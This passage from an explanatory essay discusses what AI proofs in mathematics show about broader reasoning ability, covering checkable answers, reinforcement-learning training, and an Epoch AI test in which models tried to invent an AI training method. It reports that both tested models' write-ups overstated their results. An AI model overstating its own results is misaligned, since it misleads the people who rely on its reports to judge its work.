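Few other subjects have anything like Lean. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Bubeck goes further in an interview with OpenAI's podcast, which The Decoder reported, saying that the training methods are not specific to mathematics and so other sciences should benefit. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematical results can't show which view is right, because they all come from a field where answers are easy to check.

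These proofs also reveal little about prompting. Some began with a single prompt, and Wei's olympiad model used no tools, but developers had trained the models by reinforcement learning to reason at length and then let them run for a long time. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes how a three-person team at OpenAI set out to train its olympiad model to think for hours. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes projects added tools such as Lean. The results are therefore evidence about prompting combined with this training, long run times and, in some cases, tools. They do not show that a zero-shot question, a few examples or a request for written steps can draw comparable ability out of a model without that training.

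### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested invention outside pure mathematics by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method of training AI models that worked as well as one people had recently devised. The models had not been exposed to the human method, so, as with an unsolved problem, they could not have recalled the answer. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

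Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939, in July. That ability evidently did not carry over to this task, even though AI research involves a good deal of mathematics and programming. One difference is that a new training method has to be tested in slow, expensive experiments, whereas a program can check a proof line by line. Such a check would also have exposed an exaggerated claim immediately.

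Epoch also tried two newer models, which did better. But both had already learned of the human method in training, so their scores measure how well they could reconstruct and apply a known idea, not whether they could have invented it. Even with that advantage, neither fully solved the task. This is a single test, and the models that failed it most clearly were older than those that produced the November proofs, so it can't show that AI is unable to invent outside mathematics. It does count against treating a mathematical breakthrough as proof of equal ability in other kinds of research.
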